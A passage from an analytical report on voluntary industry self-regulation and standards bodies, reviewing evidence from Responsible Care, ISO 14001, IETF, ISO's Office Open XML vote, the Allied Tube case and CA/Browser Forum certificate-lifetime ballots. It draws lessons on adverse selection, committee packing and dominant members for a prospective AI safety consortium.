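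The first column is also weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks. Most of the firms that were members in 1990 already belonged to the trade association when it adopted the Responsible Care codes, so they hadn't joined for the label and may mostly have wanted the association's lobbying. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's later data on the same industry, 89 percent of members' plants belonged to firms that were in the association before the programme began.

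The firms that joined later are a better test because they knew about the codes when they signed up. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, but the coefficient is about half as large and barely distinguishable from zero. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

#### How fast members improved

King and Lenox found that members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of other firms, by 0.045 a year on their scale (standard error 0.014). The gap is small in any one year, but over six years it would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

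King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly emission cuts became about 11 percentage points larger, while members' cuts grew by less than 2 points. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members were improving, but not much faster than before they adopted the codes. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members.

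Comparing each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The estimated gap for firms grew to 0.070, but it became much less certain because this method uses only data from the few firms that joined or left. For individual plants, the gap was close to zero.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account better for firms choosing whether to join. If firms that find it hard to cut pollution tend to join for help, members will look bad even if the programme works. So they looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that shouldn't directly affect pollution at a particular plant. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but shouldn't change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. They also used whether the firm had belonged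 to the trade association before 1989. This is more debatable, since firms that joined a lobbying group early may differ from others in ways that affect pollution.

In a working version covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the main estimate was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by about 5 percent. The margin of error ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase, so there may have been no effect. The same version also reported increases of 7 to 9 percent from models that let the effect differ between periods, but these were only weakly significant.

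The 2013 published version covers 3,278 plants and reports considerably larger estimates. Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent and pollution relative to plant size by 15.1 percent. We shouldn't put much weight on the exact size of these estimates, because they changed so much between versions. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

In the working version, membership had the worst effect on plants that had been relatively clean, and some of the dirtiest plants may have improved a little. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that shared advice helped the dirtiest plants, while cleaner ones used the label as an excuse to relax.

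#### Other signs of success

The codes covered more than pollution. Nash describes a study in which researchers interviewed staff at 16 mid-sized members about what had changed. Some firms said Responsible Care had made little difference beyond more paperwork, while others had reorganised their environmental work around it. But all 16 now demanded more of their distributors and checked how their carriers handled chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Members seem to have found it easier to enforce standards on their business partners than on one another.

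Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one company did much less damage to the share prices of companies with related operations, according to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. King, who also worked on the emissions study, calls the programme a financial success but finds the combination of the two results worrying. Investors seem to have rewarded the industry for a programme that had not made its members cleaner.

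Investors may have had good reason to stay calm. Share prices responded to accidents, whereas the other studies measured routine pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that plant managers may have given priority to the code on preventing accidents, because the Bhopal disaster had prompted the programme. If accidents became less likely or less severe, investors were right to worry less about them. Without direct evidence on accident prevention, it's hard to know how much of their calm was justified.

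If a safety consortium's label reassures investors and governments too early, it reduces the outside pressure that made firms want rules.

### Whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins

If careless firms join because nobody will throw them out, a programme that expels members should attract better firms. Lenox and Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade-association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. As Lenox summarises the results, firms that polluted more were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, unlike the less successful ones.

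Lenox presents expulsion as a likely explanation rather than a proven one. There were only four programmes, and they differed in other ways. Causation could also run the other way, since an association whose members are mostly clean can expel a laggard without losing much support or income.

The chemical distributors' association shows how expulsion can work. It introduced its own code in 1991, and Nash reports that it suspended several companies for failing to submit their first self-assessment on time. All of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. In 1998 it voted to require site inspections, and it expelled nine more companies for refusing them.

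Apart from the companies that missed the deadline, all of these firms lost their membership because they refused to be checked. By April 2000 inspectors had visited more than 120 members and found only three that needed a second inspection. Perhaps the firms that would have failed had already left, or the inspections were easy to pass. Inspectors looked mainly at whether a firm had the right procedures, and much less at how well these worked.

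The distributors adopted inspections for convenience rather than out of public spirit. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to audit their distributors, so a distributor with many suppliers faced many different audits, and a single inspection by an outsider was less trouble. An AI consortium might find it easier to agree on outside checks if its members' large customers were already demanding checks of their own.

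### Outside audits and ISO 14001

The most encouraging evidence about voluntary programmes comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. A site that wants certification must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities, and set up a way to correct problems. Firms may declare that they meet the standard without an audit, but ISO strongly encourages outside certification, which requires an audit every year. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

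In other respects, ISO 14001 looks prone to adverse selection. Any firm can join, however bad its record. A certified site doesn't have to show that its pollution or legal compliance has improved, and Potoski and Prakash found no apparent mechanism for punishing members that fall short.

They nevertheless found that certification helped. They studied 3,709 US sites, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001, and measured the share of 2000 and 2001 that each site spent in violation of air pollution law. Certification reduced that share by about 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months, while the average site was in violation for a little under three months over the two years. The estimate is imprecise because so few sites were certified, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

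Potoski and Prakash, like Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, had to allow for firms choosing whether to join. They used emissions, among other data, to estimate which sites were likely to seek certification, then adjusted the comparison. This works only if emissions don't otherwise affect legal compliance. Potoski and Prakash argue that emissions mostly don't, because American air pollution rules tend to specify equipment and reporting procedures rather than amounts of emissions.

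Certified sites also did better on pollution, which is a separate measure from legal compliance. *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), which covers more than 3,000 sites, found that certified sites reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

Later results are less uniform. Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied American manufacturers of transport equipment in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*. Certification reduced on-site releases only at the 10 percent of sites that released most, and it didn't reduce the waste that sites sent elsewhere. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also cite a study of Quebec paper mills in which certified mills did worse.

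Potoski and Prakash suspect that ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care partly because of its outside audits, which make it harder to join and do nothing. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the programs also differed in other ways. ISO 14001 certifies individual sites, whereas whole companies joined Responsible Care. Joining ISO 14001 was also a separate decision with a substantial cost, while most Responsible Care members received the codes through a trade association they already belonged to. A company that chooses to pay for an audit may be more committed in ways that the statistics don't measure.

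The results for the dirtiest sites complicate the case for keeping weak performers out. Weak performers do the most damage to a programme's label, but they may also improve the most. A consortium may be able to admit them and get that improvement if outsiders check its members, but otherwise it may only damage its label.

### What happened as programmes grew

Most of these studies compare members with non-members at a given programme size. That comparison shows whether a programme works, but testing for dilution requires measuring what changes as more firms join. None of these researchers tracked the founders' performance as new members joined.

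King and Lenox looked for signs that dirty companies were rushing into Responsible Care or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations, and found neither. The firms that left were dirtier than those outside the programme. Newcomers' performance did not change significantly after they joined. These findings count against a rapid version of the collapse in the example above, where careless recruits drive out careful founders. But the test was weak, because the programme grew only from 130 firms to 160 in those six years.

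Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's estimates for separate periods don't show a steady decline in members' performance either. In the working version, members' plants polluted about 9 percent more than comparable plants in 1990–92, 5 percent more in 1993–95, 2 percent more in 1996–98 and 9 percent more in 1999–2001. These figures are uncertain enough that the differences between them may mean nothing. If Responsible Care was ineffective, it seems to have been so from the start, which its weak rules explain better than its later recruits do.

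They also estimated what would have happened if the 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had all joined and responded as existing members did. Pollution relative to plant size would have risen significantly at 377 of them and fallen significantly at 17. Expanding a programme that doesn't work can therefore spread its failure to more plants. The estimate leaves out any effect of the recruits on existing members, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger expect to be harmful too. If many of the newcomers were free riders, everyone else would have less reason to make an effort.

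Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*, argue more generally that programmes run by governments can have "high growth or high standards -- but not both." They compare several programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency. One of these, the 33/50 programme, began in 1991 and asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals. A manager could enrol a company just by sending a short letter that promised a reduction of any size in any one of the chemicals, and about 1,300 companies joined. The agency sent every participant the same certificate and didn't check whether they kept their promises. For up to 40 percent of the companies, it couldn't work out how large a reduction they had promised.

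Performance Track, a later programme, offered more valuable rewards, including fewer routine inspections, but was harder to enter. After nearly eight years of recruiting, it had only about 500 sites.

We would expect this pattern if demanding rules keep firms out, which is different from new members weakening the rules. The 33/50 programme was undemanding before anyone joined. It may still be relevant to a consortium that wants to grow, because the founders could make the rules easy in advance to avoid keeping firms out. But a government agency sets the entry terms and doesn't have to bargain with the firms it admits, so we can't tell from these programmes whether recruits would use their votes to lower a standard.

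ISO 14001 also shows that a programme with outside audits can become large. It had more than 36,000 certified sites worldwide by 2001, and in the US it had about ten times as many members as Performance Track, despite somewhat similar requirements. This may be partly because firms have to manage their environmental effects but don't have to reduce them by a set amount. A consortium that set a hard limit on what its members can do might not grow so easily.

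*Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) comes closest to a direct study of growth. It compares countries with different levels of ISO 14001 adoption between 1991 and 2005. Across 138 countries, 1 percent more adoption was associated with about 0.064 percent less sulphur dioxide pollution. If the relationship held for larger increases, doubling the number of certified sites would be associated with about 4 percent less. Potoski and Prakash found no significant relationship for water pollution, which they could study in 72 countries. They had expected a weaker effect there because water pollution is less visible, so firms get less credit for reducing it.

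The sulphur dioxide result suggests that wider adoption can bring a larger total benefit, though countries where many firms seek certification may also be cutting pollution for other reasons. The result doesn't rule out dilution, because total pollution could keep falling as more sites join even if each new site achieves less than the one before, or if early members have begun to make less effort.

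Potoski and Prakash also expect a label to become less useful once almost every firm has it, because it no longer distinguishes one firm from another. If firms follow costly rules mainly to earn the label, very wide membership could reduce their effort even when every recruit is as careful as the founders. This is a serious problem for a consortium that offers buyers assurance. It matters less for a consortium whose members mainly want to prevent accidents at rival firms, since they benefit from their rivals' precautions even if the label loses its value.

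## How voting rules and new voters change a standard

Studies of environmental programmes tracked what recruits did about pollution, but not whether they tried to change the rules. Technology standards bodies offer better evidence on attempts to change rules, because companies and engineers join them mainly to influence what a standard says, outsiders can often see the drafts and votes, and some of these bodies have grown very quickly.

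### Who votes and what it takes to pass a text

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on. It has no formal membership, according to *Governance, Process, And Getting Things Done*, and people take part as individuals. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes how they make decisions. Anyone can send a draft to a working group, which debates it mostly by email. The group's chair then judges whether there is "rough consensus", which has no formal definition but implies support from well over 51 percent of active participants. If the chair decides there is, the draft goes to a steering group of about twenty people, who ask the whole IETF for comments, hear appeals and can send the draft back.

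Four other bodies have more formal rules for membership or voting. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises the languages of web pages. IEEE, an engineers' association, wrote the Wi-Fi standards. ISO's members are national standards organisations, and most members of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) are companies.

| Body | Who decides | What passes a text | How it handles objections |
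|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone who takes part | Rough consensus, in the chair's judgement | Steering group reviews them and hears appeals |
| W3C | Member organisations | Consensus, with no formal objection outstanding | A council rules on formal objections |
| IEEE | Individuals, or organisations with one vote each | 75 percent of yes and no votes, with 75 percent of ballots returned | Committee answers comments and sends changes back to voters |
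| ISO | National bodies, one vote each | Two thirds of full participants' votes, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Members discuss comments and try to resolve them |
| ETSI | Members, with votes weighted by turnover | Consensus if possible, otherwise 71 percent of weighted votes | Chair seeks agreement before calling a vote |

How a company can gain votes depends on the standards body. It can't join ISO, but it can join the national committees that decide how countries vote. A large company can send more engineers when IEEE counts individuals, but needs other organisations to vote with it when IEEE counts organisations. At ETSI, the largest companies have dozens of times as many votes as the smallest, so admitting ten start-ups changes little. IETF chairs don't simply count supporters, which makes recruiting less useful but gives the chair a lot of power.

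Supermajority rules make it easier to recruit enough people to block a text than to pass one. Under a two-thirds rule, one newcomer who votes no cancels out two who vote yes, and under a 75 percent rule, one cancels out three. This gives recruits who want to keep a consortium's requirements an advantage over recruits who want to strengthen or weaken them.

Standards bodies use consensus less often than people tend to assume. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole collected the rules of 59 bodies, mainly in computing, telecommunications and electronics, for *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (2006). About 34 percent approved standards by majority vote, 27 percent by supermajority and 13 percent by consensus. They found no information for the rest.

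### How commercial interests slowed the IETF

The IETF began in 1986 with mainly academic and government researchers, and in 1990 its meetings drew about 100 people. Then businesses moved onto the internet, and the share of IETF participants from the private sector rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 percent by 2001. Simcoe asked whether this made it harder for participants to agree.

He measured commercial participation with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. For each draft, he calculated the share of email domains on the working group's mailing list over the previous year that belonged to commercial organisations. His main data covered 2,601 drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that went through at least one revision. He measured the time from a draft's first submission to its final revision.

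Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as working on harder technology. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with other documents that working groups publish but the IETF doesn't endorse as standards. The same chairs and reviewers handle both, but companies have little reason to fight over the other documents. If commercial participation delays only the standards, conflict over them is a likely cause.

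He found roughly that. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days (standard error 1.9) to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Commercial participation in working groups rose by about 30 points over the period, so a typical standard took around eight months longer. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

The estimate keeps the same direction under different methods, though its size varies. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, it fell to 5.4 days per point. He also worried that authors might move a controversial draft off the standards track to avoid a fight, which would hide some of the conflict, so he used the wording of each first draft to predict what its authors had originally intended. This raised the estimate to 12.3 days, though with a much larger margin of error.

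Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to bargain with. A company active in several groups can give way in one in return for support in another, or offer to license its patents. However, this result was weaker and lost statistical significance when he compared documents from the same group. If it holds, independent experts could also slow a consortium down, because they have few favours to trade.

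#### Numbers or interests?

Simcoe measured the mix of participants, not their number, so his results don't show that larger groups are slower. His theoretical model gives a reason to expect larger groups to be faster. Each committee member in the model sponsors a design, and the designs improve from round to round. In each round, the member with the best design offers it to the others with concessions such as cheap patent licences. The committee adopts it only if everyone accepts.

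Some delay is useful here because a better design may come along. Members wait too long only if winning brings them a private profit and concessions hurt the winner more than they help the losers. Adding members can lengthen or shorten the delay. In a very large committee, each member has so little chance of winning that it gains little by holding out, and the delay approaches its ideal length.

The IETF's growth therefore seems to have caused delays because the new participants had money at stake in particular technologies. The same number of researchers with no such stake would probably have caused much less delay.

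Simcoe's results also show no sign that the standards got worse. In earlier drafts of the paper, he found that standards that took longer were later cited more, which wasn't true of the unendorsed documents. The arguments may have improved the standards, as the model would predict, or people may argue longer about the standards that matter most.

### Why compromise often produces vague or optional clauses

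Under consensus, a member that dislikes a draft can usually get it changed without defeating it, by objecting until the others offer different wording. New conflicts are therefore likely to show up first as delay, and then as a text that lets each side keep its existing practices.

IETF documents give words such as "must", "should" and "may" fixed meanings, so changing one "must" to "should" can turn a requirement into advice. A group can also offer two methods and let each company choose between them, or leave a disputed term undefined. Each of these changes makes the standard less stringent, even though its title and length stay the same.

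A group can also publish a text without endorsing it. IETF participants told Simcoe that drafts meant to become standards occasionally ended up this way, but that drafts meant for publication without endorsement didn't become standards during review. One proposal, for finding other computers on a local network, went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before the IETF published it for information only.

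The delay alone could matter a great deal for an AI consortium. If members release new models every few months, a testing rule that takes effect eight months late may come too late for a whole generation of them.

#### Breaking a deadlock

Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat this kind of bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. A company with a good design has reason to hold out longer, so waiting helps to pick the better design, but the delay is a significant drawback.

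Suppose there are two designs, one worth 10 to the industry and the other worth 6, and only their sponsors know which is which. Tossing a coin immediately gives an average of 8. A war of attrition that always picks the better design gives 10 minus whatever the industry loses from the delay, so the coin toss is better if that loss is more than 2.

Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral person who can break deadlocks may do better than either method, even without knowing which design is best, possibly because a limited wait gives the sponsors of poor designs time to drop out. They also find that reducing each side's gain from winning shortens delays and can encourage companies to improve their proposals. An AI consortium could let an independent chair break deadlocks, although members might then disagree mainly about who should be chair.

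### When companies can choose another body

A company that can't get its way in one standards body may go to another or found its own, a practice called forum shopping. Chiao and colleagues tested a theory of how forum shopping affects what standards bodies demand.

In the theory, a company wants users to adopt its technology. Users consider how good the technology looks, what they can infer from a standards body's endorsement, and what the company concedes, such as free use of its patents. A company with an obviously attractive technology can choose a friendly body and concede little, while one with a weaker technology needs a more sceptical body's endorsement and also has to concede more.

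Chiao and colleagues scored each body from zero to four on how friendly it was to companies that sponsor technologies. A body received one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority, and being founded since the mid-1990s. They included the voting rule because practitioners told them that bodies with majority voting were more willing to approve a standard. They then scored the concessions each body demanded on patents and disputes.

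Friendlier bodies demanded less, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores. Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 on friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others, but only about 9 percent of the bodies, roughly five, had such a rule. Chiao and colleagues also tested the components of friendliness separately. Only being a special interest group and having an all-corporate membership were consistently related to weaker demands, so a body's membership seems to have mattered more than its voting threshold.

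These data cover rules from 2002 and include only bodies that had survived until then. They don't show that any body relaxed its demands as it grew, and patent concessions are very different from safety requirements. The results suggest that competition between bodies matters, since the relationship was stronger in fields with many bodies. An AI developer has few established consortia to choose from, but it can refuse to join any.

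### Steel against plastic

Committee packing means recruiting members or voters shortly before a decision to win it. The best-documented case concerns a safety standard, the American National Electrical Code.

In 1978 a company called Carlon asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing stood to lose business. The responsible panel approved the plastic tubing in December 1979, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, but the association's members still had to vote on it at their annual meeting.

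Lawyers for both sides described what happened in the oral argument transcript of the US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). The association had 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote. Allied, a steel-tubing company, signed up 155 people, including employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director, and paid their dues and expenses. Together, the steel companies had 230 votes at the May 1980 meeting, where the plastic lost by 394 to 390.

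Allied's recruits made up about half a percent of the membership but cast a fifth of the votes. Without them, members would have voted for the plastic by 390 to 239. The association barely grew, so its size can't explain the result. A small group with a shared interest decided the vote because almost no other members took part.

A justice asked whether it would also have been wrong for Allied to phone steel companies that were already members and urge them to attend. Carlon's lawyer thought it probably wouldn't have been. So a rule delaying new members' voting rights would have stopped Allied's recruits, but not an organised minority of existing members.

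It is harder to judge whether the vote weakened or strengthened the standard. It kept a product out of a fire-safety code, which preserved the stricter text, and it may have protected the public as well as the steel companies' sales. Allied's lawyer pointed out that the lower courts had found some scientific evidence that the plastic was dangerous in a fire. Carlon appealed within the association and lost, and the directors then refused an interim amendment, partly because of unresolved doubts about safety. In 1984 the association allowed the plastic, but only in buildings of up to three storeys.

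The jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's process for reaching consensus, even though Allied had followed the written rules. It awarded Carlon $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he saw Allied's campaign as protected lobbying, since many governments adopt the code as law. An appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision by seven votes to two in June 1988, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)*. Members of an AI consortium who pack a vote could face similar claims from the rivals they harm.

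### Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the file format that Microsoft Office uses for documents and spreadsheets. Microsoft wanted ISO to approve it, partly because some governments had begun to insist on open formats and ISO had already approved a rival one, OpenDocument.

In the months before the vote in September 2007, about a dozen countries became full participants in the responsible committee. Most of these new participants voted yes, but the format still failed. Full participants voted 17 to 15 in favour, which was 53 percent and short of the two thirds required. Opponents also cast 26 percent of all national votes, just over the 25 percent limit.

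Sweden had a similar contest on a smaller scale. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the Swedish committee just before it voted. The committee then backed the format by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions. A Microsoft employee had suggested to some partners that they would receive marketing support in return. Microsoft said this was a mistake and that it had corrected it. The new members clearly decided the committee's vote, but they had no effect on the national vote. The Swedish standards institute annulled the committee's result because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

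ISO approved the format in March 2008, after a meeting to discuss the countries' comments. This time 24 of the 32 votes from full participants (75 percent) were in favour. Countries including Britain, Japan and Denmark had switched from no to yes. Starting from 17 votes to 15, supporters would have needed 13 yes votes from new members to reach two thirds, but only five if they came from countries that had voted no. Winning over existing members was therefore much more practical than recruiting new ones.

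The text also changed after countries sent in thousands of comments. The standard ended up with a "strict" version and a "transitional" one that kept features from older Microsoft files. The strict version answered some of the critics' objections, but companies could choose the transitional one instead. Microsoft Office 2010 could open strict files but saved only transitional ones. The recruits probably weren't responsible for this compromise, since it mainly addressed complaints from countries that had voted no.

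The newcomers did cause one clear problem. A subcommittee on document formats had also gained members around the time of the vote, and it needed at least half of its full participants to return each ballot. Many of the new ones didn't, so its routine work stalled. A consortium that requires a minimum share of all its members to vote could have the same trouble, even if its recruits don't object to stricter rules.

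### IEEE 802.20

IEEE's 802.20 working group was writing a standard for mobile broadband. Engineers voted as individuals and earned a vote by attending meetings. Early in 2006, the group favoured a proposal from Qualcomm and Kyocera. Intel and Motorola, which backed a competing technology, complained about how the group was working. In June, IEEE suspended the group, citing a lack of transparency and possible "dominance" by one interest.

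IEEE replaced the group's officers, and in 2007 it gave each organisation one vote, so a company could no longer gain votes by sending more staff or paying more consultants. The standard IEEE approved in 2008 still relied heavily on technology from Qualcomm and Kyocera. The new rule may have made the process fairer without changing the content much. Rivals may also have cared less about the outcome by then, because they had put their efforts into other standards.

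This case shows that the number of members can be a poor guide to voting power, because a group can gain many voters without gaining any companies. Giving each organisation one vote fixes that problem, but a company can still recruit allies. Class voting, which the CA/Browser Forum uses for website security certificates, limits those allies' influence.

### Why safety standards are different

Most of this evidence comes from interoperability standards, which let different companies' products work together. Companies may fight over whose design to use, but nearly all of them gain from agreeing on one. A company that does less on safety than its rivals, however, may gain from a weak safety standard or from having none, so we should expect the same voting rule to have different effects on safety standards.

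The table gives invented payoffs for two companies that must decide unanimously. In the safety example, one company is careful and the other is reluctant.

| Interoperability | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| A's design | 10 | 6 |
| B's design | 6 | 10 |
| No standard | 0 | 0 |

| Safety | Careful company | Reluctant company |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 8 | 1 |
| Weak rule | 5 | 4 |
| No rule | 2 | 3 |

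In the interoperability example, both companies prefer either design to no standard. They may argue for months about which to choose, but each has a reason to give in eventually. In the safety example, the reluctant company prefers no rule to a strict one, so it has no reason to give in. Only the weak rule makes both better off. A conflict that would cause a long delay in an interoperability body may therefore produce a weak standard in a safety consortium.

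In Farrell and Simcoe's war of attrition, delay hurts both sides, but a reluctant AI company loses less from it because it can keep releasing models under the old rules while the others argue. A deadline would put pressure on the company only if missing it led to something the company liked less than a compromise, such as a strict default rule or a new law.

Compliance is also easier with interoperability standards. A company that ignores one makes products that don't connect to anyone else's, so it mostly hurts itself. Skipping a safety test, however, saves a company money, and outsiders may never notice. Simcoe recognises this limit on his findings and suggests that for codes of conduct and certification programmes, the main problem may be compliance, forum shopping or competing standards rather than delay.

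Companies can also make their products compatible without negotiating a standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, point out that they can follow a market leader or use converters between incompatible products. A converter can make up for a failed agreement on file formats, but nothing similar makes up for a developer's failure to test a dangerous model.

The estimate of eight months' delay therefore shouldn't be applied to AI safety rules, but the findings about interests are more likely to apply. At the IETF, the trouble came from participants with more at stake, and in the fire-safety vote, 155 people with the same employer or paymaster outweighed thousands of members who stayed away. Low turnout is less dangerous in a consortium of ten AI companies, where everyone knows who is voting. But a few recruits that depend on one member for money or computing power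 could still vote with it.

Self-interested voters sometimes want stricter rules, too. In the steel case, Allied wanted a strict code because it would exclude its rival's product. A large AI developer might likewise support expensive tests that smaller rivals couldn't afford, while opposing limits on its own most profitable models. Recruits with the same interests could then make one part of a safety standard stricter and another weaker.

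## When one member can set the terms

Even when members have equal votes, some may depend heavily on others. A company with one vote out of fifty can largely decide what the other forty-nine members do. Such a company often doesn't need to recruit voters, which is how the steel companies got their way.

A member is in the strongest position when it controls a market that the others need. If they can reach their customers only through that company, it can make its own rules a condition of business, whatever the group decides. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) describes a 1990 study in which Weiss and Sirbu found that buyers' market power helped determine which technology a standards committee chose. The size of the companies sponsoring a technology and the amount of technical work they submitted also mattered, but technical superiority didn't seem to.

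Staff time is a less obvious advantage. A company that lends three engineers full time will write far more of the text than ten companies that each send someone to a monthly call. Whoever writes the first draft also chooses the definitions and leaves everyone else to find the problems. Meta, for example, helped write the first draft of the White House accord.

Members' fees usually pay for the secretariat, the permanent staff who organise meetings and edit documents. If one member provides 40 percent of the budget, the staff know that some of them could lose their jobs if it left. They may avoid proposals that member dislikes without anyone asking them to.

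Board members typically decide what the group works on, who chairs its committees and when a text is ready for a vote. Leiponen suggests that companies may found new groups partly for this reason. Founders can set the agenda and keep special privileges in the rules, even if they later open the group to the whole industry.

Money, staff and board seats give a company influence inside a consortium. A company that controls a market can also act alone, which made a large difference in website security.

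### Two classes of voter

A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, supply these certificates. Browser makers such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which issuers' certificates their software will accept. An issuer that the main browsers reject can sell almost nothing, so browser makers have much the same power as a dominant buyer, even though they don't buy the certificates.

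Issuers and browser makers agree on shared requirements in the CA/Browser Forum, where they vote as separate classes. A ballot passes only if it wins two thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. The Forum had 60 voting members in September 2019, 52 of them issuers, according to *Ballot SC22* (Helme, 2019), a running tally of one vote. If all members had voted together, the issuers could have outvoted the others by more than six to one.

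Either class of member can block a ballot that the other supports. On Ballot 194, for example, all 24 issuer votes were in favour, but The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Voting* reports that the ballot would have failed without Microsoft's vote.

### How certificate lifetimes fell

In 2019, an issuer could check who controlled a web address, rely on that check for 825 days, and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825. The information behind a certificate could be four and a half years old by the time it expired. If the address had changed hands since the check, its former owner might still hold a valid certificate and could impersonate the new site. Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but browsers often miss the revocation, whereas they check expiry dates very reliably.

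In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed cutting both periods to 398 days, with support from Apple and the issuer Let's Encrypt. The table shows how the Forum voted on this ballot and two later ones.

| Proposal | Voting closed | Issuers: yes, no, abstain | Browser makers: yes, no, abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the limit from 825 to 398 days | 9 September 2019 | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
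| Adopt browser makers' own rules, including 398 days | 16 July 2020 | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| Reduce the limit in steps to 47 days | 11 April 2025 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

The 2019 ballot needed yes votes from 21 of the 31 issuers that voted yes or no, and it got 11. In his *Ballot SC22* message, Bailey (2019) explained why the issuer Entrust had voted no. He objected that the proposers were addressing hypothetical problems and had not provided a full security analysis. He also cited a survey by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81 percent of the customers who replied opposed the change and 70 percent had no automatic way of replacing certificates. Those without one would have had to replace certificates by hand about twice as often.

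#### Apple acts alone

Early in 2020, at a Forum meeting in Bratislava, Apple announced that it would impose the limit anyway. Its software would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that lasted more than 398 days. In *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, Helme notes that Safari had only about 18 percent of the browser market, but he considers that easily enough. Few website owners would want a certificate that failed for nearly one visitor in five.

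In *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson (2020) wrote that she would have preferred the Forum to agree on the change, but that "the ball is already rolling." She then asked whether Mozilla should also limit how long issuers could reuse their checks on web addresses.

That July, Sleevi proposed copying several of the browser makers' own rules into the shared requirements. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020), he argued that issuers already had to satisfy the strictest combination of those rules, and that a common text would reduce confusion and let auditors check them. Seven issuers that had opposed the 398-day limit in 2019 now voted yes, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign. Four voted no again, one abstained and eight didn't vote.

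The seven hadn't necessarily changed their minds. Apple's software would have rejected the longer certificates even if the ballot had failed. HARICA, an issuer that had abstained the year before, showed reluctance in *VOTING BEGINS* (2020), where it voted yes but still described the 398-day limit as controversial.

Compliance was easy to check because issuers' certificates appear in public logs with their dates. Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy* that the company had issued some certificates that exceeded the new limit.

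#### Down to 47 days

Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the next reduction in certificate lifetimes in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). By March 2029, certificates may last no more than 47 days, and issuers may reuse a check on a web address for no more than 10 days. The information behind a certificate will then be at most 57 days old, compared with 1,650 days in 2019. The schedule became binding on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025). The issuer SSL.com moved to 198-day certificates in March 2026 and will reduce them to 100 days in March 2027 (SSL.com, *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*).

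No issuer voted against the schedule. Of the 20 that had opposed the shorter limit in 2019, six now voted yes and three, including Entrust, abstained. New members did not decide the result. Eleven of the 25 issuers in favour don't appear in the 2019 count, but without them the issuers would still have approved the schedule by 14 votes to none.

Apple's decision in 2020 was probably only part of the reason. When the Forum considered shorter lifetimes in 2017, Let's Encrypt was the only issuer in favour and the browser makers split two against two, as Helme recalls in a blog post on *Ballot SC22*. By 2019 more than a third of the issuers that voted supported the idea, so opinion was already moving. Issuers also had something to gain by 2025. Sectigo, one of the proposal's sponsors, uses *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates* to advertise its software for renewing certificates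 automatically, which customers need much more when certificates last only 47 days.

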